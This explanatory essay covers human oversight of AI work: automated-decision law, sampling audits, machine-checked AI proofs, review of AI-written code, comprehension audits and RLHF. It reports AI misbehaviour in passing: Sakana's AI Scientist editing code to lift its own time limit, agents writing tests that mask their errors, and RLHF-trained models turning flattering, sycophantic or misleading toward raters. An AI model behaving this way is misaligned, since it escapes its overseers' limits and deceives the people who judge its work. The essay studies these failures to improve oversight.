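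The Act's list of high-risk uses includes police assessments of a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, so it would cover VioGén if a weighted questionnaire counts as AI. For health insurance, the list covers setting prices and assessing customers' risk, but does not mention private insurers' reviews of claims.

Under the 2024 text, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, with public authorities given until August 2030 for systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The original dates may therefore not be when an organisation has to comply.

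Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

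Because the rule covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation could try to avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. Guidance from European data protection authorities says that such a token gesture does not count. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A doctor who signed 50 denials in a minute would fail that test. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that if a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score can itself be the automated decision. The SCHUFA judgment does not directly govern VioGén, because police work falls under a separate directive with a similar rule, but the 95% acceptance rate would be relevant under the court's reasoning.

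### Checking a sample properly

An organisation that cannot review every decision carefully can review a random sample carefully. Suppose an auditor examines 300 randomly chosen approvals in full and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of drawing 300 correct decisions in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. (For a sample of n with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases.)

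This works only if the auditor can recognise errors. An auditor who finds none has shown only that the error rate is below about 2% if they would notice half of all errors, or below about 5% if they would notice a fifth. The outside reviewer who read van Terheyden's medical record found something wrong with his denial, but an auditor who checked the same codes against the same list as the software would have found nothing wrong.

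Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. That would have been enough time to examine 300 of them for 20 minutes each. If the auditors had found 15 errors, the estimated error rate would have been 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 8%. That rate would mean about 15,000 wrong denials in two months, which would be a strong reason to change the list. Even if the auditors had found no errors, there could have been nearly 3,000 wrong denials, so patients would still need a way to appeal.

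Auditing VioGén would be harder, because an attack on a woman rated at low risk does not prove that the rating was wrong. Auditors could instead ask specialists to interview a sample of women and assess their risk without seeing the scores. A random sample of 300 would probably miss the worst failures, because about 0.03% of the women VioGén has assessed were later killed. The police would have to investigate each of those deaths separately.

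## Mathematical proofs that people cannot follow but a computer can check

Cigna could have learned a lot by examining 300 of its 300,000 denials. Checking only a sample of the steps in a mathematical proof is much less useful, because one wrong step can invalidate the proof. But a computer can check every step if someone writes the proof in a precise enough language, and then it matters much less whether the person presenting the proof understands it.

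Mathematicians needed computers to check proofs before AI began writing them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, since no researcher can personally verify every result. In 2013, for example, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it only in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

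### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker most popular among mathematicians, needs a formal statement and a formal proof. The statement expresses the theorem in Lean's language. The proof shows how the theorem follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems. A small part of the program, the kernel, checks each step against the rules of logic.

A proof that 2 + 2 = 4 shows how basic these steps are. Lean builds the natural numbers from 0 and an operation S, which gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules define addition: n + 0 = n, and n + S(m) = S(n + m).

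1. Since 2 is S(1), the second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1).
2. The same rule turns 2 + 1 into S(2 + 0), which gives S(S(2 + 0)).
3. The first rule turns 2 + 0 into 2. That leaves S(S(2)), which is 4.

If someone claims that 2 + 2 = 5, the same steps lead to 4 = 5, and the kernel rejects the proof.

A research proof may need millions of lines, but the kernel checks them in the same mechanical way. Its result depends only on the steps of the proof, not on whether a person or an AI wrote them or how convincing the accompanying explanation is. By contrast, radiologists who saw a program's marks on a mammogram let those marks influence their own search. The kernel also checks the whole argument, whereas software tests try a program on only some of its possible inputs.

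The kernel is still a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, its developers received a report of a bug that let it accept false proofs and fixed it an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. A separate checker did not have this bug, and the developers promise in their release notes (Lean, 2026) to invest in more independent checkers.

### What the checker leaves to people

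A block of Lean code is not enough to show that someone has proved a theorem. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists five questions to ask about it:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the code in a proper project, so that others can run it with the same versions of Lean and its libraries? | Look at the project's files |
| Does the project compile without errors? | Run it |
| Does that process include the file with the main proof? | Look at the project's files |
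| Does the proof use only Lean's three standard axioms? | Run one command |
| Does the theorem say what its author claims? | Ask an expert to read the formal statement |

The fourth question matters because Lean lets users add their own axioms, even false ones, or skip a proof by writing "sorry". The command shows whether a proof relies on either.

The fifth is harder to answer. For example, subtracting one natural number from another in Lean has to produce a natural number. There are no negative natural numbers, so 2 − 3 equals 0.

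Suppose a company announces an exact formula, f(n), for how many primes there are below any number n. As evidence it offers a Lean proof of this statement:

`∀ n : ℕ, f n - primesBelow n = 0`

In words, for every natural number n, f(n) minus the number of primes below n is 0. In ordinary arithmetic, a difference of 0 means that two numbers are equal, so a reader would conclude that the formula is exact. In Lean, the difference is also 0 whenever f(n) is too small. Even the useless formula f(n) = 0 satisfies the statement. For example, there are 25 primes below 100, and in Lean 0 − 25 = 0. The kernel is right to accept the proof, but the proof establishes only that f(n) is never too high. The company should have written `f n = primesBelow n`.

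People discover some mistakes in a formal statement when they try to prove it. Kevin Buzzard, a formalisation expert at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. An obvious way to write this in Lean lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement is then false, so nobody could prove it, and the author would eventually find out why. If a mistake instead makes a statement too easy to prove, it can go unnoticed. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, describes a theorem whose assumptions can never hold. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

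An expert can spot the Fermat mistake in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Buzzard describes a statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The startup Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind that statement are about 5,600 lines long, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern.

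He considers the existence of a proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. A proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a group off the list, because the statement would then be false and could not be proved. But a definition that was too broad would only make the theorem easier to prove, so a proof would not reveal that mistake.

Checking a statement written in Lean requires understanding both the mathematics and Lean. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives mathematicians instructions for using AI to verify their own papers. Those who cannot read the resulting statement would have a reliable check on the proof, but would be trusting the AI about what has been proved.

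Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, already includes statements of well-known problems, such as Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, that its maintainers have checked. Comparator, a tool described on Reservoir, can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly the statement in a separate file. People have to read that file and the definitions it uses, but not the proof.

### Millions of lines in a day

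In November 2026 Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading them nonstop at one line a second would take more than six months. *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude* (Linford, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof within a day.

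Not everyone has a computer powerful enough to repeat such a check. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and it worked. Using a machine from the company whose proof he was checking made the check a little less independent, which is a good reason for several people to compile a large proof on their own computers.

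### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026).

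OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. A tired reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean's kernel would have rejected the step that relied on it.

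Three of the roughly 400 manuscripts without code were withdrawn. We can't infer an error rate from this, because hardly anyone could have read many of the manuscripts in a day. The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake, because the later papers built on the first.

Even when a paper came with Lean code, its main result had not always been checked either. Buzzard writes that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or roughly one in eight, the code did not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Buzzard suspects that it published before some of the formal proofs were complete. Still, a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

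### Who understood the proofs

One of the manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof has a Lean certificate, but Aaronson wrote in a 7 October post on *Shtetl-Optimized* that apparently almost none of the released proofs had yet been understood by any human. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving this conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and asked OpenAI's model Astra to piece together claims scattered through it.

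Relying on one AI model to explain another's work is normally risky, but the certificate limits the harm here. Even if a bad explanation misled Moshkovitz about how the proof works, the theorem would still be true.

A month later the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. The proof rules out a large quantum speedup for answering yes-or-no questions about most random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) describes how its research system found the proof with a non-public Anthropic model. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson writes that he had not yet understood the proof but believed it because it has a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. Four of those experts had already written an exposition.

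Lean and expert readers can each catch errors that the other misses. If the formal statement were subtly wrong, Lean could still accept a proof of it, but people who understood the argument would probably notice the mistake. Experts can overlook a gap in a proof. Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted proof that turned out to be fallacious, which Lean would not have accepted. Few pairs of checks in law, medicine or government are as independent as these.

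Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song carefully verified an AI-generated argument about minimum spanning trees themselves, then simplified and clarified it. A minimum spanning tree connects all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. Researchers had wanted an algorithm that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

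Rewriting an argument is also a demanding way to check it, since the authors have to know what each part is for before they can remove or replace it. They could still make the same kind of mistake as other human readers, but unlike most of the lawyers who filed invented cases, they evaluated the work before they signed it.

### When the person presenting the result cannot judge it

Even when a proof is correct, the announcement about it can be false. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that the earlier model GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, pointed out that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. The model had found existing papers, and Weil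 deleted his post.

Weil had relayed the claim, and Bloom was the one who could evaluate it. Lean would not have helped, because it can show that a solution is correct but not that it is new.

An amateur with an AI proof they do not understand could be in a better position than Weil if they claim only that the theorem is true. If the proof is in Lean and the statement is already in Mathlib, nobody has to trust the amateur's judgement. If the proof is in ordinary prose, a mathematician has to read all of it. AI has made papers easy to produce, but refereeing them still takes a lot of work. In *On AI Disclosures*, one of a series of essays about this problem, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should require authors to disclose in detail how they used AI. Referees would then know where to be suspicious, but they would still have to do the reading.

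### Who should sign

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, describes authors as people who take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. Companies have not agreed on how to apply this to AI. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

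Listing Claude as an author may accurately describe where the ideas came from, but Claude cannot bear the consequences if they are wrong, whereas a company can. In August an OpenAI spokesperson said the company took responsibility for the correctness of its results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). In October the company promptly withdrew the three faulty manuscripts. However, a company's name does not show whether anyone there understood the proof or whom a puzzled reader should ask.

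The dispute is easier to resolve if credit and accountability can be separated. The spanning-tree authors credited AI with the main ideas and put their own names to the result. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes giving people credit only for contributions that standard AI tools cannot reproduce, including "assuming mathematical responsibility". This seems a better model than either company's, at least for papers that someone has evaluated.

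Readers of a machine-checked proof rely less on the person who signed it than readers of a legal brief do, because other people can run the check again. But someone still has to take responsibility for the rest of the paper, including its citations and its claim that the theorem the computer checked is the one in the title. Moshkovitz found many of the citations in the Unique Games paper irrelevant and confusing. In *No. 031*, Torres (2026) describes a project announced by the mathematician Terence Tao, in which mathematicians revise OpenAI's manuscripts to fix incomplete citations and unclear proofs, work that readers would normally expect an author to do.

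### Whether a proof nobody understands is enough

Mathematicians disagree about how much is gained when a computer confirms a theorem but nobody knows why it is true. The Leiden Declaration holds that proofs provide understanding as well as certainty, and that mathematics also produces the judgement people need to use it and to ask new questions. On this view, the computer's confirmation provides only part of what a proof is for. If a computer confirmed the Unique Games Conjecture, a student who knew that it was true, but not why, would have learned no method to try on the next problem.

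By contrast, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that problems should not be kept unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working, though he wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics. He argues that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He also points out that many results in pure mathematics later turned out to have practical uses.

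People can often use a theorem without following its proof. Aaronson and Ambainis had shown years earlier what their conjecture would imply about quantum computers. Once PSI proved the conjecture, they knew those consequences held, even though Aaronson had not understood the proof.

Even before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians relied on some that nobody fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no human had understood all of it. While formalising it, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. The computer check made the result more certain than human reading had.

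Juhász's side has the better case that such theorems are worth having, since a true theorem is useful even before anyone can explain it. But the Declaration is right that work remains after a proof is certified, and formalising mathematics in a hurry could make that work harder. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's abilities but warn that a badly run effort would probably do lasting damage. For instance, many later theorems could come to rely on an overly broad definition before anyone noticed the problem.

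A certificate can also make it less risky to look for a proof that people can understand. Moshkovitz thinks there may be a more natural proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, using a different code from the one in OpenAI's paper. She can now look for it without worrying that the conjecture might be false.

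## Engineers and scientists who approve AI-written code and analysis

A proof checker can certify a proof because the theorem states exactly what the proof must establish. Most software has no such statement. The requirements for a payroll program, for example, are only partly written down, and the people who asked for it know the rest. Software teams have therefore relied on code review, in which an engineer other than the author reads a change and approves it before it is added to the shared code.

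Code review catches defects, spreads knowledge of the system to at least one more person, and establishes who is responsible for the change. All of this works best when the reviewer understands the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Bacchelli and Bird, who found in 2013 that reviewers considered understanding a change their main challenge. It also cites McIntosh and colleagues, who found in 2014 that participation in reviews predicted how many defects turned up after release.

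Software can do some of the searching for defects, and an engineer can still sign the approval, but knowledge of the system spreads only if a person learns it. When people wrote the code, the author usually understood a change even if the reviewer had skimmed it, but perhaps nobody understands a change that one AI writes and another reviews.

People also seem to learn less from approving AI-written code than from writing code themselves. Shen and Tamkin, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote, ran randomised experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster. A company that gives its junior engineers' work to AI may therefore run short of senior engineers who can review the AI's work.

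### How much code people still read

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and says human review has become a bottleneck. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the share at his company is 80%.

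It is much harder to find out how much of this code anyone reads. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that publishes figures on how well its staff understand AI-written work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well people oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves. According to Bodkin and colleagues, it also reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task while a person supervises and approves the result, and the person can do this without understanding the result.

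OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These interventions show that people were paying attention, but an engineer who sees a program crash can send the agent back to work without reading any of the code.

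Some teams have openly stopped requiring people to read the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product of about a million lines of code in five months without writing any by hand. The engineers may review changes but do not have to, and agents do almost all the reviewing. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more.

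Individual users also give AI more autonomy as they gain experience. CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* reposts figures from Anthropic on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching for trouble instead of approving each step, which could well be the better way to supervise it.

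### Too much to read before it is too hard to read

Bodkin and colleagues argue that AI will produce more work than people can review long before that work becomes too difficult for them to judge. Researchers in scalable oversight have mostly worried about the difficulty.

Lopopolo reports that the team merged about 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. If these added up to a million lines, the average change was about 670 lines long, and each engineer was responsible for roughly 2,300 new lines a day. Reading them at 300 lines an hour would take nearly eight hours. The engineers could presumably have understood any page of this code, but reading all of it would have left them no time for other work.

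Bodkin and colleagues looked for the same pressure in 2,135 public code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted 2.8 times as much code per quarter by the end. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell from 4.0 in early 2024 to about 1.8 on these changes and 1.4 on changes with traces of AI.

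The share of changes that somebody reviewed would have shown almost none of this. Multiplying the two trends suggests that reviewers wrote somewhat more comments in total than before but spread them over nearly three times as much code, so they were probably not getting lazier.

Fewer comments could also mean that the code had fewer problems, or that software had already caught the small ones. The researchers also counted automatically generated files, which need little discussion. They say the decline suggests reduced attention, and the data can support little more than that. Review dropped most clearly for 42 accounts that submit very large numbers of changes. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by spring 2026.

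Bodkin and colleagues conclude that approving AI-written work without comprehension is "meaningless". They are discussing a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which said that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval. If the approver does not understand a new training method, requiring their approval cannot stop a bad one. This is mostly right about approval as a check, though an engineer who cannot follow a change may still have good evidence about it from tests. Approval also makes that engineer accountable for the change.

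### An oral exam for engineers

Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI laboratories test whether their staff understand what they are building. The audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors with access to the laboratory's code and records choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They choose some pieces at random and others because of warning signs, such as a team that is producing more code and discussing it less.
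2. The auditors study the work and prepare questions without telling the team.
3. They call in the people who directed the work and accepted its results, at short notice, for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes.
4. The team explains how the work is designed, how the code behaves, why they made their main decisions and what the results were. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer. Nobody has to explain why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that.
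5. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. Each important aspect needs at least one person who understands it, and a single critical gap is enough to fail.
6. After a failure, the laboratory must pause the work and any release that depends on it until the team can show that it understands. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

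The team can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals are not supposed to be penalized for a bad result, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they do not know.

A fictional case in the paper, which an AI model drafted, illustrates why understanding a summary would not be enough. A team has built a program that tests different versions of a model, gives each a combined score and passes the best one to other teams. The team leader describes the program correctly and explains why it uses a combined score. When an auditor asks what happens to a test run that stops early, the leader says the program excludes it. The team fails the audit because a colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so a version that never finished its safety test could come out on top.

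The leader's summary was accurate but incomplete, and a reviewer who read only the summary would have been satisfied. The follow-up question exposed the gap because it was about an unusual case, which summaries usually leave out.

In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a test that gave a strange result, gets a normal result and reports only the normal one. He knows he has not found the cause, and when the auditor presses him, he admits he cannot justify leaving out the first result. He still passes, because the audit tests understanding, not scientific judgement. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep the two separate so that people will be honest about mistakes, but this means a team can pass with work that is wrong.

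### Cost and cheating

The audits take few hours from the people being audited. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the laboratory's, not counting setup. The auditors would spend around 45 hours on expert preparation and discussion for each 90-minute meeting, and few people outside the laboratories have the necessary expertise.

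A few audits can reveal a widespread problem but not a rare one. If teams fail to understand a quarter of their work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand 5% of it, 90 audits are needed for the same chance.

The estimate leaves out the larger burden. To be ready for an audit at any time, engineers would have to understand much more of their code than many of them now do, and they would lose some of the speed they gained from AI. Bodkin and colleagues would regard that as the purpose of the audits, but a laboratory racing its competitors might be tempted to make the audits easier. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that only a rule binding every laboratory would fully remove this temptation.

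A team could also cram for an audit, though short notice and unscripted follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors ask what people understood when they approved the work. A team that appointed one person to study each project in advance would probably pass, but this does little harm because someone would then understand the project. It would be worse if auditors who had relied on AI to understand the code asked only the questions that the AI suggested.

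Bodkin and colleagues expect that the prospect of an audit will make people more careful. They cite an early study by Mosier and colleagues of people who felt accountable for their decisions. Skitka's randomised experiments are better evidence, and suggest that people pay attention to whatever they expect to answer for. But nobody has tried a comprehension audit. If every team passed a pilot, that might mean either that the teams understood their work or that the questions were too easy.

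### The fly that stood in for the others

Scientists who use AI to analyse data face a similar problem, because the wrong method can produce a result that looks correct. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do ordinary lab work.

In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked when a small light was on and when it was off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. Its answer fell within the permitted margin, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. They then checked its method and found that it had used one fly to represent all the others, and that fly, by chance, walked at about the average speed.

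Suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 millimetres per second, an average of 3. An agent that copies the third fly's data five times also gets 3, but now all five flies seem to behave identically, so a scientist would be far too confident about the effect of the light. The agent might instead copy the fifth fly's data and get an average of 5.

Ryo, the lead researcher, also described how a small slip can spread through a whole analysis. An agent was labeling each moment of a fly's walk according to whether a leg was on the ground or moving. Ryo could check the labels quickly without reading the code. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. But the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, and an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label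 by one video frame. The program still runs without errors and the lines still alternate, so Ryo's check misses the mistake, just as the navigators' triangle can miss an error that moves all the lines together.

Passi and Singh use such cases to argue that effective oversight has four components:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret the steps the agent takes.
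- **Control:** the user can limit the agent's tools, data and permitted actions.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop or correct the agent before an error spreads.

Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh found that companies that build agents tend to provide buttons for pausing and approving, but do much less to help users understand what they are approving. Recording everything does not help much either. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. A user who wanted to check their method would have had to read about as much text as a research paper.

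For this reason they want the builders of agents and the organisations that deploy them to share responsibility for oversight. Users can't click on a number to see which steps produced it unless the builder provides that feature, and only the deployer can give them enough time, the right expertise and the authority to stop the agent. Users who have none of these become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, meaning they take the blame for failures they had little control over.

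The argument is persuasive about who has the power to improve oversight. But shared responsibility can lead everyone to assume that somebody else has checked, as the two law firms in *Lacey* did. Passi and Singh partly address this by asking deployers to specify in advance who can halt an agent, demand a rerun or inspect its records.

### Tests and a second AI

People who cannot read all the code can still test it by giving the program an input and comparing the result with the right answer. Passing shows that the program works for that input, and a large set of tests can catch most ordinary mistakes. But tests cannot show that the program works for inputs nobody thought of, and the fly test shows that even a right answer can come from a wrong method.

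Tests are also weaker if the AI that wrote the code writes them too. Suppose a shop wants to give a discount on orders "over £100". An AI takes this to include orders of exactly £100, writes the code, and then writes a test to confirm that a £100 order gets the discount. The test passes because the code and the test contain the same misunderstanding. On the OpenAI team that Lopopolo describes, the agents wrote the tests as well as the product.

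Tests or limits that an agent can rewrite are not independent of it, and the agent may even change them. Passi and Singh recount how Sakana AI's research agent, the AI Scientist, ran into a time limit on its experiments. It tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

A second AI can read every line, which people no longer can. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read each proposed change, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third would have been an improvement.

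However, Anthropic presents these as mistakes that its human engineers had missed. The result is weaker evidence of how well Claude would review its own code, since an AI that misunderstood a request while writing the code may misunderstand it again while reviewing. Using a different company's model as the reviewer may not solve this, because Hossain and colleagues found that leading models are wrong on the same cases far more often than independent judges would be.

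When a second AI reviews code, its bug reports are easier to trust than its approval because people can check them. If it reports that a program crashes when a customer's name is blank, anyone can enter a blank name and see whether it crashes. A review that finds no problems gives people nothing specific to test. Teams can therefore use AI reviewers freely to find bugs, while treating a clean review as fairly weak evidence that none are left.

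### Who signs for the code

Contributors to the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on most of the world's servers, must add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. The project's rules on coding assistants forbid AI agents from adding this line. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI wrote, add the line themselves and take full responsibility for the code.

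Like the rule for lawyers, this establishes who is responsible for a change, but not whether that person read it. A maintainer who receives the change could run a small comprehension audit by asking a few follow-up questions.

### The comparison with compilers

Some engineers would say that relying on unread code is nothing new. Programmers have long used compilers, which translate their code into machine instructions, and few read the result. They also build on libraries of other people's code that they have never opened. If that was safe, perhaps they don't need to read AI-written code either.

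Engineers have reasons to trust compilers this way that don't apply to AI. A programming language has precise rules, so engineers can tell from their own code what the program should do, without reading the compiler's output. If the output does anything else, the compiler is wrong. An English request leaves many decisions to the AI, as the £100 order shows. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action. Engineers who don't read the AI's code haven't seen those decisions.

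Compilers also have a long track record on the same job. Many people use the same version, and when one of them finds an error, the maintainers can fix it for everyone. But an AI writes new code for each request, and perhaps only one team will ever run it.

Libraries are a closer match, because they too contain decisions that their users never examined. A popular library has maintainers who know the code and many users who may notice a fault. Even so, Heartbleed, a serious security flaw, was in OpenSSL, one of the most widely used libraries on the internet, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Scientific software has often had much less scrutiny. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026) notes that small academic teams wrote many popular research tools with little time for testing. AI-written code could be better than some of these tools and still have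 faults.

The comparison with compilers works best where someone has stated exactly what the code must do. Scientists are now using coding agents to modernise old research tools, and the old program can supply the right answers. They can run both versions on thousands of data sets and look into every difference without reading much of the new code. This check does not depend on the AI's understanding of the task, but it will not catch any mistake the new program has copied from the old one.

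## Training AI on the verdicts of people who cannot judge the work

An old research program can supply the right answers for testing its replacement. Most of what people ask an AI system to write has no such reference, so developers have long relied on people's opinions of the answers. Developers also use those opinions to train the system, so raters' mistakes can reappear in its later answers to other people.

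### How training from human feedback works

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people usually being able to judge an answer faster than they can write a good one.

1. People, often paid contractors, compare answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score, and a larger gap between two scores means that a person is more likely to prefer the higher one.
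3. The AI system writes new answers and the reward model scores them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

People don't see most of the answers in the third step, because asking about each one would cost too much. The system therefore learns what the reward model scores highly. Those scores only estimate what people approve of, and approval is only a rough guide to what is right.

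Suppose raters see a plain answer that is right and a confident answer that is wrong, cannot tell which is right, and 60% of them choose the confident one. The reward model learns to score confidence slightly higher. Training a system to maximise that score then favours a confident tone in every answer, not just 60% of them. Developers usually limit how far training can move a system from its starting point, which weakens this effect but does not reverse it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a similar bias in raters' choices can make a system increasingly agree with its users.

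According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed Anthropic's training data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF. In tests of how it described products for sale, the same model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and misleading true statements than before RLHF.

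In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

### Raters who approved more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure this with real people. In one task, a model answered a question about a story of several thousand words and argued for its answer, and raters had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a short program, and computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program and write their own tests.

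The researchers trained the story model with two reward models. For the programs, they imitated a hurried rater by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong answer, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

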